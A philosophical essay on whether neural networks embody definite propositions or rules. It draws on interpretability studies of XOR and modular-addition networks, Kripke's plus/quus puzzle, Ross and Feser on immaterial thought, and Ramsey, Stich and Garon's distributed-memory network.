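Structured propositions offer a simpler explanation. A premise and a conclusion with different structures are different things to believe, and inferring one from the other can take work. For example, "if A then B" and "if not B then not A" are equivalent but differ in structure. Many people who are told that B is false fail to infer from the first that A is false, although they would infer it immediately from the second.

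A defender of coarse-grained content can accept these facts and attribute the difference to the vehicle rather than the content. Two brain states could store the same information in different formats, much as two maps can show the same coastline in different projections, and one format may make a given inference easier. Differences in inference therefore show that the states differ in some way, but not that their content differs. The main advantage of treating the difference as one of content is that it fits how we ordinarily report beliefs, as when we say that someone believes the axioms but doubts the theorem.

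Structure can also divide contents too finely. "A and B" and "B and A" have different structures, but few people would count them as two thoughts. A defender of fine-grained content has to say which differences in structure make a difference to content. Lewis thought that the word "proposition" is used for several purposes and that structured objects may suit some of them.

The coarse-grained view seems right for the two-neuron network, because the network does the same thing with equivalent formulas. The view is also defensible for people, but only with extra assumptions about language and memory.

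### Networks tied to a formula's form

Semantic encoding cannot support fine-grained content. It compares only models and ignores any hidden neurons, so a network's inner steps cannot help to choose between equivalent formulas. Some other methods, however, connect a network to the way a formula is written.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez mention the tensor product method, which Paul Smolensky published in 1990, as an encoding that does not use semantic information. It gives each symbol and each position in a formula a numerical code, multiplies each symbol's code by the code for its position, and adds the results. Suppose A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), and the first and second positions have the same two codes. Then "A or B" gives the pattern (1, 0, 0, 1) over four units, and "B or A" gives (0, 1, 1, 0), so equivalent formulas correspond to different states. But if we exchange the codes for the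 two positions, the first pattern represents "B or A", so only someone who already has the codes can tell which of the two formulas a pattern represents.

Another approach lets sentences be partly true. Logic Tensor Networks, for example, train a network to make a formula as true as possible on a scale from 0 to 1. In one common scheme, "not A" has the value 1 − A, "A or B" has the larger of the two values, and "A and B" has the smaller. In ordinary logic, "A" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and not B)". But when A is 1 and B is 0.5, the first formula has the value 1 and the second has the value 0.5. Training can therefore penalize a network differently for two formulas that are equivalent in ordinary logic.

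Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Neural Networks by Many-Valued Logic*, develop a precise correspondence of this sort. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted input, or 0 if that input is negative. Łukasiewicz logic, a system with truth values from 0 to 1, has these operations:

- ¬x = 1 − x
- x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)
- x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)

When the only values are 0 and 1, these operations are "not", "or" and "and". A ReLU unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes x ⊙ y.

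To turn a network into a formula, Zhang and Bölcskei replace the ReLU units with units whose output cannot exceed 1, find a formula for each of these, and substitute the formulas into one another layer by layer. This works for networks that have whole-number weights and biases, and inputs and output between 0 and 1. Their main theorem is that any two such networks that compute the same function can be turned into each other by a series of rewriting steps, each following an axiom of the logic. The theorem relies on C. C. Chang's result that the axioms suffice to turn any formula into any other with the same truth values. Zhang and Bölcskei also announce extensions to rational and real weights, which matter because training rarely produces whole numbers.

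If activations are read as degrees of truth, the function a network computes determines a formula up to equivalence in Łukasiewicz logic, which is a stricter standard than ordinary equivalence. In ordinary logic, "x and x" is equivalent to x. With the Łukasiewicz conjunction ⊙, x ⊙ x is 0.8 when x is 0.9, so a network that computes x doesn't compute x ⊙ x.

It does not settle which of the remaining equivalent formulas the network embodies. Networks with different architectures can also yield the same formula. In an example from Zhang and Bölcskei, two such networks both produce x ⊙ x ⊙ x ⊙ x ⊙ x ⊙ x. One combines a group of four x's with a group of two, while the other forms a pair and uses it three times. A single line of symbols does not show this difference, so they keep a graph that records which formula belongs to which unit.

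The graph is closer to what a defender of fine-grained content wants, since it preserves how the network builds its result. But the formula within each unit still depends on convention. The procedure removes a unit's inputs one at a time in numerical order, so renumbering them can turn x ⊙ y into y ⊙ x. How we read the activations is also a convention, and reversing it turns x ⊙ y into x ⊕ y, just as it turns AND into OR.

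## A trained XOR network with thousands of valid circuit readings

A defender of fine-grained content can still appeal to the steps by which a network reaches its output. "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" are equivalent formulas for exclusive "or" (XOR), but they go through different intermediate values:

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
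|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can build a network of threshold units for each formula. In the first network, two hidden units (units between the inputs and the output) each add the inputs, with thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5. If high means true, they compute "A or B" and "A and B". The output unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and is high if the result is above 0.5. In the other network, one hidden unit is high when A minus B is above 0.5, the other when B minus A is above 0.5, and the output is high when either hidden unit is.

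The hidden layer of the first network is in the same state when only A is high as when only B is high, so nothing in that layer could be computing "A and not B". The mechanism therefore seems to favour one formula over its equivalent, whereas premise 4 of the argument is that no intrinsic property can do this. This depends on our deciding that high means true, which is a separate problem. The next question is whether the same holds for trained networks, where nobody designed the steps.

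### Two ways to search a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm that a trained network runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria guarantee a single explanation, by which they mean an account of what the algorithm is and where in the network it runs. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough for a computer to check the candidate explanations one by one.

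One strategy starts by locating a circuit, which is a part of the network that contains at least one path from the inputs to the output. Researchers test a circuit by running it without the rest of the network. The circuit error is the share of inputs for which the circuit's output differs from the full network's, and a perfect circuit has an error of zero.

Next, we interpret the circuit by assigning a logic gate to each unit, layer by layer. This requires a threshold that separates the activations that count as 0 from those that count as 1. The mapping is consistent if translating a unit's activation into 0 or 1 always gives the same value as translating the preceding units' activations and then applying the gate.

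The other strategy starts from a formula and looks for units that could carry its intermediate values. It tests them by intervention:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activation of the units in question.
2. Run it on another input, the base, but replace those units' activation with the recorded one.
3. Make the same replacement in the formula, and check whether the network and the formula give the same output.

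Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which the network and the formula give the same output after the replacement. A score of 1 for every intermediate value is perfect causal alignment. Two binary inputs give sixteen pairs. Suppose A and B are both true in the source and both false in the base. If a unit carries "A or B" in the first formula, the replacement makes "A or B" true while "A and B" stays false, so the output should change to true. If the unit carries "A and not B" in the second formula, the output should stay false, because "A and not B" is false in both runs.

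### What the searches found

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR. Méloux and colleagues count 56 formulas for XOR built from "and", "or" and "not" with a depth of at most 3, meaning at most three nested operations. They treat formulas that differ only in order as the same.

In their search for circuits, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect ones, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. In the other search, they tested only two candidate formulas and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, with at least one for each formula. A mapping is minimal if no more inclusive mapping already covers it. The researchers did not count swaps of 0 and 1 as new interpretations, so the duality of AND and OR does not inflate these numbers.

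The paper's appendix shows where the interpretations come from. It describes another XOR network of the same size, with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations, and lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Some of these differ in the activation threshold that separates 0 from 1. One unit is most active when both inputs are low, less active when one is high, and least active when both are high. With a threshold of −0.003 it computes "not both", and with a threshold of 0.321 it computes "neither". It is one of Shagrir's three-level units, except that training produced it.

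Other interpretations differ only in cases that never arise. A unit in the second layer receives signals from two units that, on one interpretation, compute "not both" and "neither". "Neither" is never true when "not both" is false, so the second-layer unit never receives that combination. We can therefore interpret it as computing either "both inputs are false" or "the first input is false". Consistent mapping allows both interpretations because it doesn't have to cover combinations that never arise. Chalmers's requirement that an implementation also cover those combinations would decide between the two, since a researcher could set the two earlier units by hand and see how the second-layer unit responds.

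Méloux and colleagues used interventions to test all 56 formulas on this second network, and only four aligned with it. All four use "A and B" and "A or B", or their negations, as intermediate steps, so "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" is not among them. Two of the four differ only in which activations count as true, and the other two contain a redundant step. The results also conflict with some of the circuit interpretations. The unit that could compute either "not both" or "neither" aligns only with "A or B" or its negation, though this test used the whole network rather than the circuit.

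The large totals therefore count more than differences in content. If the same formula aligns with two different groups of units, the vehicle differs but the content need not, because a network can compute the same thing twice. The main example bears on which proposition a network embodies because both formulas tested aligned with it, not because they did so in 159 ways.

### Larger networks and harder tasks

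Adding units made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search for circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search for formulas. These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that included 70% or more of the network.

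Training a network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly from four to six. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall because a network with more tasks should use its units more efficiently. If that is the reason, the counts for single-task networks may be a poor guide to brains, which use the same neurons for many things. But we can't tell from only six logic gates how far the number would fall with more tasks.

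They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, so they split it in two and searched the last few layers, which had three units each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these can be joined to any valid circuit in the first part, and the whole first part is itself a valid circuit, so the full network has at least 3,209. This shows that realistic data does not remove the ambiguity, but the part they searched was about as small as the XOR networks.

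Later studies of language models have had mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. Interchangeable circuits don't threaten definite content, since they may all carry out the same steps. Circuits that do different things are more of a problem, though even they may differ in ways unrelated to equivalent formulas.

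### Would a stricter test select one formula?

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out, and they ask why anyone should dismiss a quite different explanation because it has one more unit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two equally small explanations are mirror images of each other, so no preference for simplicity could choose between them. Simplicity also depends on which gates we start with. If XOR is a basic gate, the simplest formula is "A XOR B", which has no intermediate steps. Even if one formula were the simplest, it isn't clear why a network should have to embody it, since people often think in roundabout ways.

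Méloux and colleagues place more hope in a stricter use of causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's so that corresponding interventions on the two have matching effects. In the strict version, each variable in the algorithm has its own group of units, much like the separate regions Chalmers requires. Méloux and colleagues would also like an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out.

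The strict version can miss algorithms that trained networks seem to run. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are either both matched or both mismatched. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find these steps in separate groups of units, but they found them after rotating a layer's activations, which means treating certain weighted sums of activations as the variables. A function that redescribes activations like this is called an alignment map.

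*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if we allow any reversible alignment map, however complicated, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses any information about the input, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. If a layer still contains the whole input, a complicated enough map can compute any of the algorithm's intermediate values from it. The theorem doesn't apply to the first of the two hand-built networks because its hidden layer doesn't preserve the difference between "only A" and "only B".

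Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models. In their test, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate value, which records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, the algorithm reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which could not do the task. This suggests that the maps had learned the task themselves. Accuracy was low on names that had not appeared in the maps' training.

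Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to Putnam's and Searle's arguments about rocks and walls, and call it stronger. They still accept that a network implements every algorithm that aligns with it under some reversible map, because each alignment gives us a way to control the network. But they deny that all these implementations are explanatory. In one of their examples, a circuit compares the first pair of objects but never uses the result, and instead works out the final answer directly from all four objects. We can still find the natural algorithm in this circuit by redefining its variables, but to imitate a change to the first comparison, we have to rewire another part of the circuit as well.

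They propose judging an explanation by how well it predicts new cases. If a child really compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed when the second pair consists of arrows instead of faces. This is a sensible test. Geiger and colleagues tie it to what we want to explain, but how a system handles new cases is a fact about the system. The test is of little use for XOR, though, because XOR has only four possible inputs. For the test to distinguish two networks that use different steps, the networks would have to differ on inputs between 0 and 1, or in what they learn next.

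Many researchers allow only linear alignment maps, such as rotations, and the theorem does not apply under that restriction. Sutter and colleagues' own results give the restriction some support, since linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on a fully trained model. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they behave like a variable the network may not have. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in the network each variable is.

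Another suggestion is to use several criteria at once. Méloux and colleagues recommend a framework modelled on cognitive neuroscience, in which an explanation must pass several independent tests at several levels of description. This would remove some candidates but might not leave exactly one.

Finally, we could give up on uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations cannot be unique, because each depends on a level of detail, and proposes studying when two of them are equivalent. This works for an engineer who wants to predict or repair a network, but not for someone who holds that a network state is the thought that p and not the equivalent thought that q, at least if the computational steps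 are supposed to determine which thought it is.

Méloux and colleagues show that three criteria, circuit error, consistent mapping and interchange intervention accuracy, often fail to select one formula. This does not prove premise 4, because there may still be a fact about which formula a network uses. Finer interventions might reveal it, and in the second network they excluded 52 of the 56 formulas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends richer interventions for networks with several pathways that could each produce the behaviour. Some networks may also compute XOR in two ways at the same time, in which case there would be two correct answers.

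### Computing by a formula and believing it

Even if a better test showed that a trained network computes XOR as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", we would know its procedure but not yet what any of its states means. A calculator can multiply by repeated addition without believing that multiplication is repeated addition. People can also reach the same belief by different procedures. To find out whether exactly one of two lamps is on, one person might check that at least one is on and then that they are not both on, while another checks whether the first is on without the second, and then the reverse. Both end up believing that exactly one lamp is on, as might a third person who heard it from a friend.

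The network also goes through the same steps whether its output is high or low. When both inputs are high, it computes the formula without taking it to be true.

One could reply that the steps are part of the content. If propositions are structured, a thought that consists of "at least one" and "not both" differs from one that consists of "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". The two hand-built networks show the same pattern of activity when only A is high, but their weights and thresholds differ, and that difference is intrinsic to them. The reply is coherent if the vehicle includes the weights and thresholds as well as the activity. But we would still need a reason to count earlier steps as parts of a thought rather than just its causes. When people add up a bill, we don't usually say that every item on it is part of their belief about the total.

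The intermediate states would also need contents of their own. Geiger and colleagues say that an inner state represents something if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state could be wrong. In the task with two pairs, a state that meets these conditions can represent that two faces have the same expression. But they assume that the inputs and outputs already have content, and leave open where that content comes from. Similarly, a hidden unit in an XOR network could mean "at least one lamp is on" only if the inputs already stood for lamps.

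## An adding network and the rule it follows

XOR has only four possible inputs, so two rules that agree on all four cannot differ on a later case. Addition has infinitely many possible inputs, but anyone who adds has done only finitely many sums, and those sums also fit countless other rules that give different answers to new ones. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke used this fact to argue, on behalf of a sceptic he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, that nothing about a person settles which rule they follow.

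### Plus and quus

Suppose that a woman has never dealt with numbers as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

In that case, she should have answered 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. Nobody, including Kripke, believes the suggestion, but if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. The sceptic lets her know everything about her own mind and past behaviour. If she still can't find the fact, the sceptic concludes that it doesn't exist. The same reasoning then applies to what she means now.

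An instruction that she memorized at school doesn't help, because its words are as open to deviant interpretation as "plus" is. Kripke's sceptic raises the same objection to mental images and feelings. Nor does it help that addition is the simpler hypothesis, because people don't seem to find out what they mean by looking for the simplest explanation of their past answers.

### The dispositional answer

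A natural reply is that she means addition because she was disposed to give sums. She had never met 68 + 57, but she would have said 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Kripke's three objections:

- Dispositions are finite. Most numbers are too long for anyone to take in before dying, so the sceptic can redefine quus to diverge from addition only for those.
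- Dispositions include errors. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to call that a mistake, but if her dispositions fix what she means, she has correctly computed some other function.
- Dispositions concern what she will answer, whereas what she means determines what she ought to answer.

Paul Boghossian's survey *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) connects the first and last of these by pointing out that if someone means plus, there are infinitely many truths about how they ought to apply the sign. The last objection is weaker than it first appears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he meant only a hypothetical "ought", on which she should say 125 if she wants to keep to what she meant. A theory that explained which answers count as correct would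 mostly meet that demand.

Simon Blackburn answers the first objection by comparing a person's disposition to add with a glass's disposition to break. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, a person may be disposed to give the sum of two enormous numbers, which is the answer she would reach by repeating her usual procedure often enough. Boghossian replied in 2015 that the glass could be near Alpha Centauri without changing, while the person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With such a brain she would also beat the world chess champion, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to do so now.

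Blackburn's appeal to procedures is more promising than his example of the glass. Adding in columns uses only 200 basic steps, one for each pair of digits with or without a carried 1, and a person can show that she has mastered all of them. But this leaves open why doing the same thing in the millionth column counts as continuing her procedure. Kripke's sceptic will say that she may have been following a procedure that changes at that column.

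Jared Warren (2020) allows for errors by proposing that someone means addition if she reliably gives sums in normal situations, when she is clear-headed and nothing interferes with her thinking, and if her share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero as she does more sums. He defines "normal" without mentioning meaning. The Encyclopedia objects that a person who meant a quus-like function and kept making mistakes could also fit this description, and that we can exclude this case only by requiring that the person mean addition. The objection seems to damage Warren's explanation of single slips less than his whole theory, because he can explain why a tired person's answer of 28 is wrong but not why a rested person's sums are right.

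Others, including David Lewis, add a requirement that we prefer the more natural function. Primitivists hold that the fact that someone means addition is basic and can't be explained in other terms. Kripke calls this desperate, because it leaves mysterious how a finite state could cover infinitely many cases. Boghossian has more sympathy for primitivism about thoughts than about words. In his 2015 paper he argues that if facts about meaning are definite, non-semantic facts cannot determine them. Two people could then be alike in every physical respect and disposition, even though one meant plus and the other quus.

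### Transformers that add modulo 113

Kripke's argument relies heavily on inaccessibly large numbers, so a machine that adds without them makes a useful comparison. Addition modulo 113 gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, as a clock does with 12. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which leaves 17. The 113 numbers from 0 to 112 form 12,769 ordered pairs, few enough for a computer to check every one.

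Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task. A transformer, the type of network used in current language models, turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, its embedding, and combines the embeddings in attention layers and layers of ordinary units. The main network had one layer of each kind and was trained on 30% of the pairs.

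The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Before grokking, the network was a real example of something like a quadder, since its answers matched addition on about 3,800 pairs and differed from it on most of the others. Researchers could discover this by testing the other pairs, without settling what the network meant.

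Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network reached its answers. Their account has four steps:

1. The embedding places each number on a circle. The number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the circle's frequency.
2. The middle layers add the angles of the two inputs, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
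3. For every possible answer c, the last layer computes the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds the scores from several circles and picks the answer with the highest total.

A single circle would barely separate the right answer from its neighbours. At frequency 1, with inputs 50 and 80, the correct answer, 17, scores 1 and 18 scores 0.998. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that higher frequencies give sharper peaks, but also extra peaks at wrong answers, which the other circles have to cancel. The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, 17 scores 5 and 18 scores about −2.

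The evidence includes interventions as well as correlations. Scores of the predicted form account for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70%.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers came to call this procedure the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and described a second procedure, the Pizza. It starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

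An ordinary clock face shows why this works. The pairs 6 + 8 and 12 + 2 both come to 2 o'clock. The midpoint between 6 and 8 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint between 12 and 2 lies in the direction of 1. Since 1 and 7 are opposite each other, both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint.

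The method fails for opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums differ. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close to it. The Pizza's score therefore has an extra factor, which depends on the distance between the inputs:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

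Zhong and colleagues held the attention constant in one network. There, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs from a single circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network was 32.8% accurate with one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six. A network with normal attention behaved like a Clock. Many others behaved like neither a Pizza nor a Clock, since only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles.

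These results date from 2023. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) has since treated Clocks and Pizzas as two versions of one algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, under which, for example, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine a number below 91. Each circle narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that is in all the groups.

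In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the same disc of midpoints in both. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in normal training. If this is right, Nanda and colleagues' second step needs revising, but their evidence about the output scores can still hold.

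Two papers from 2026 extend the circular account to other tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* finds the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates images of the answers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* concerns a transformer that multiplies modulo 113, which had seemed to use a much less intelligible method. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so one can multiply two of them by adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. An analysis using a transform suited to multiplication revealed circles in this network too.

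This history gives some support to the view that a network's steps are a matter of fact. Researchers disagreed about the steps, examined the same published networks and found evidence against one side. But the description they agreed on is more abstract and does not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. Whether two networks embody the same formula then depends on how much detail a formula has to capture, and examining the networks does not settle that.

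### What a complete check settles

If a network gives the right answer for all 12,769 pairs, its outputs determine the function from input symbols to output symbols. Any rule that differs from addition modulo 113 for even one of those pairs contradicts the outputs, so the finitude objection does not apply within this domain.

Errors are harder to account for. During training, the circular mechanism took shape before the network's answers to unseen pairs improved, because memorized answers still interfered. One could say the network was already adding but making mistakes, or that it was not yet adding. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network would do with only the five frequencies left, and this measure started to improve before the accuracy on unseen pairs did. Using this measure to identify errors resembles Warren's appeal to normal situations and has a similar weakness, because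 they chose the five frequencies by examining the finished network, which already added well.

Checking every output does not settle what the symbols mean. If the symbol for each number k stands for 2k instead, the network still adds modulo 113, since 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). If it stands for k + 1, the network computes x + y − 1 for inputs x and y. Similarly, the network that multiplies the numbers from 1 to 112 also adds modulo 112 if each symbol stands for an exponent. Checking the outputs also cannot distinguish between equivalent formulas, such as "add the numbers and take the remainder" and "rotate by one angle, then by the other", which give the same table. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the same kind of network using group theory, the general study of operations like addition and rotation, which yields another formula.

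It also leaves open which rule applies beyond the domain. One rule adds all whole numbers modulo 113, while another does so for numbers up to 112 and gives 5 for anything larger. The trigonometric formula does not favour the first rule, even though cos(wa) has a value when a is 120, because the network does not calculate cosines from numbers. It looks up a stored list for each of its 113 symbols, and it has no list for 120. So there is no fact about what it would output for 120, and since nothing in it favours either rule, the only definite thing it computes is the finite table.

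### Ross's argument

Ross thinks that a person who adds does something no table can capture. He argues that such thinking is not wholly physical because it has a definite form, which covers every possible case even in a single case, and no physical process has a form that definite.

His best support for the first premise comes from logic. Someone who reasons "if p then q; p; therefore q" reasons validly only if that form never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever p and q are. If the reasoning were indefinite between this form and one that sometimes fails, it would not be valid. Similarly, a person who adds eleven and eleven is doing something that would have given forty-four if the numbers had been twenty-two and twenty-two.

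For the second premise, Ross relies on quus and on related puzzles from Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine. He says that a set of cases can't exclude every diverging rule unless it includes all possible cases. The modular network seems to meet that condition, but Ross denies that anything could. Even after a machine has used every pair of numbers, it could do the same sums again in a different order, and whatever it does, there are other things it could have done instead. A sceptic could therefore propose that the network follows the rule of adding until the year 3000 and giving 5 from then on.

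This reply proves too much. As long as the weights stay the same and the hardware works, the network will give the same answer to the same pair in any year, and its present state and the laws of nature explain why. Ross says that the laws also fit diverging functions, even for a falling stone. But then nothing physical has a definite disposition, and a glass isn't definitely disposed to break. Someone who accepts ordinary facts about what things would do can accept that the network definitely computes its table.

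Ross's argument is stronger for numbers beyond the network's range. The network does not embody addition for all whole numbers, whereas a person apparently can think of exactly that function. Ross holds that a machine computes none of the functions it fits equally well. This is plausible when the functions are unlimited addition and a rival that differs from it only beyond the machine's range. But the machine still computes addition restricted to the numbers within its range, where the two functions agree.

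### Feser's defence and the critics

Ross's reliance on Kripke creates a difficulty, because Kripke's sceptic searched the woman's mind as well as her behaviour and found nothing that meant plus. If the argument works, it seems to make thought as indefinite as machinery. Feser answers by separating concepts from everything else in the mind. On the Aristotelian view that he and Ross share, sensations, mental images and even a dog's desire for food are material. Concepts differ because they are universal and exact. Feser points out that anyone can understand the difference between a figure with 1,000 sides and one with 1,002, though nobody can picture it. He would therefore expect no image or feeling to mean plus. Thinking still depends on the body in this view, since Feser (2017) holds that the intellect can do little without sensation and imagination.

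Peter Dillard criticized the argument, particularly Ross's use of Kripke, in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011). After Feser responded, Dillard returned to it in *Ross Revisited* (2014). One objection in this debate is that the argument confuses what we can know with what is so. Many curves pass through any finite set of points, but whatever produced the points may still have followed one particular curve. Ross insists that the indefiniteness is physical and logical, not only a limit on our knowledge. In the case of the adding network, the objection is right about pairs that nobody has tested, since their outputs are simply unknown. Ross is right about inputs that the network has no means of receiving, because there is nothing left to know.

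The other objection is that human thought is no more definite than a machine's. The bluntest version is that people don't really add, which Feser, like Ross, considers self-defeating. A more careful critic can grant that people think definitely about addition and ask what makes them different from machines. Two short rules define addition for every whole number: x + 0 = x, and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. A person can learn these rules and a computer can store them, so Ross and Feser have to say that the person grasps them in a way that leaves no room for a deviant interpretation. Kripke complains that primitivism leaves such a state mysterious. His complaint applies here too, and calling the state immaterial doesn't answer it. Someone who accepts a basic fact of this kind could also suppose, as a primitivist may, that it belongs to a living human being made only of matter.

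## A small network trained to store sixteen propositions

The earlier cases all began with a definite state, such as a unit's output or a recurring pattern of activity, and the difficulty was to say which formula or rule it embodied. For a stored belief, there may be no such state. A network can learn that dogs have fur without any particular part of it storing that fact. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) built a small network to illustrate this in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, and argued that if human memory works the same way, people have no beliefs.

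### The two networks

Their first network, Network A, has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each proposition has a code of sixteen digits, one for each input unit. The first eight digits stand for the animal and the last eight for what it has. Some of the codes are:

| Proposition | Animal | Property | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
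| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | true |
| Dogs have scales | 11000011 | 00110000 | false |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | false |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A on ten true propositions and six false ones using backpropagation, which adjusts the weights and biases step by step to reduce the error in the output. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for two propositions it was not trained on, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false). They trained Network B the same way, but added one more true proposition, "Fish have eggs".

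If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, each network has 68 weights and 5 biases. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight input units, and "Cats have fur" switches on six of those eight, so the two propositions mostly use the same weights. This is called distributed storage.

### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues contrast these networks with what they take to be the common-sense view of belief, which they call propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs have content, cause other beliefs and actions, and are functionally discrete, which means, among other things, that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

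A person can also draw a conclusion from one belief without using another that supports it equally well. Inspector Clouseau believes that the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He could infer from either of these last two beliefs that the butler is lying. People ordinarily assume that there is a fact about whether he inferred it from one, the other or both.

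Older models of memory fit this view. In the semantic networks of Collins and Quillian, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting the node for "cats have paws" leaves the rest of the memory unchanged, and a search can finish without reaching that node.

### The argument against belief

In Network A, by contrast, each weight contributes to many answers and each answer depends on many weights. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of the network represents any one stored proposition, and that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular proposition helped produce an answer.

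Ramsey and colleagues also argue that networks can store the same proposition without having anything relevant in common. Common sense treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group that psychology can generalize about. Networks A and B both store that dogs have fur, but their weights differ in many places, and a network trained on a few more or fewer propositions would differ from both. In their view, these networks share no feature that a theory of networks could describe and use in a law.

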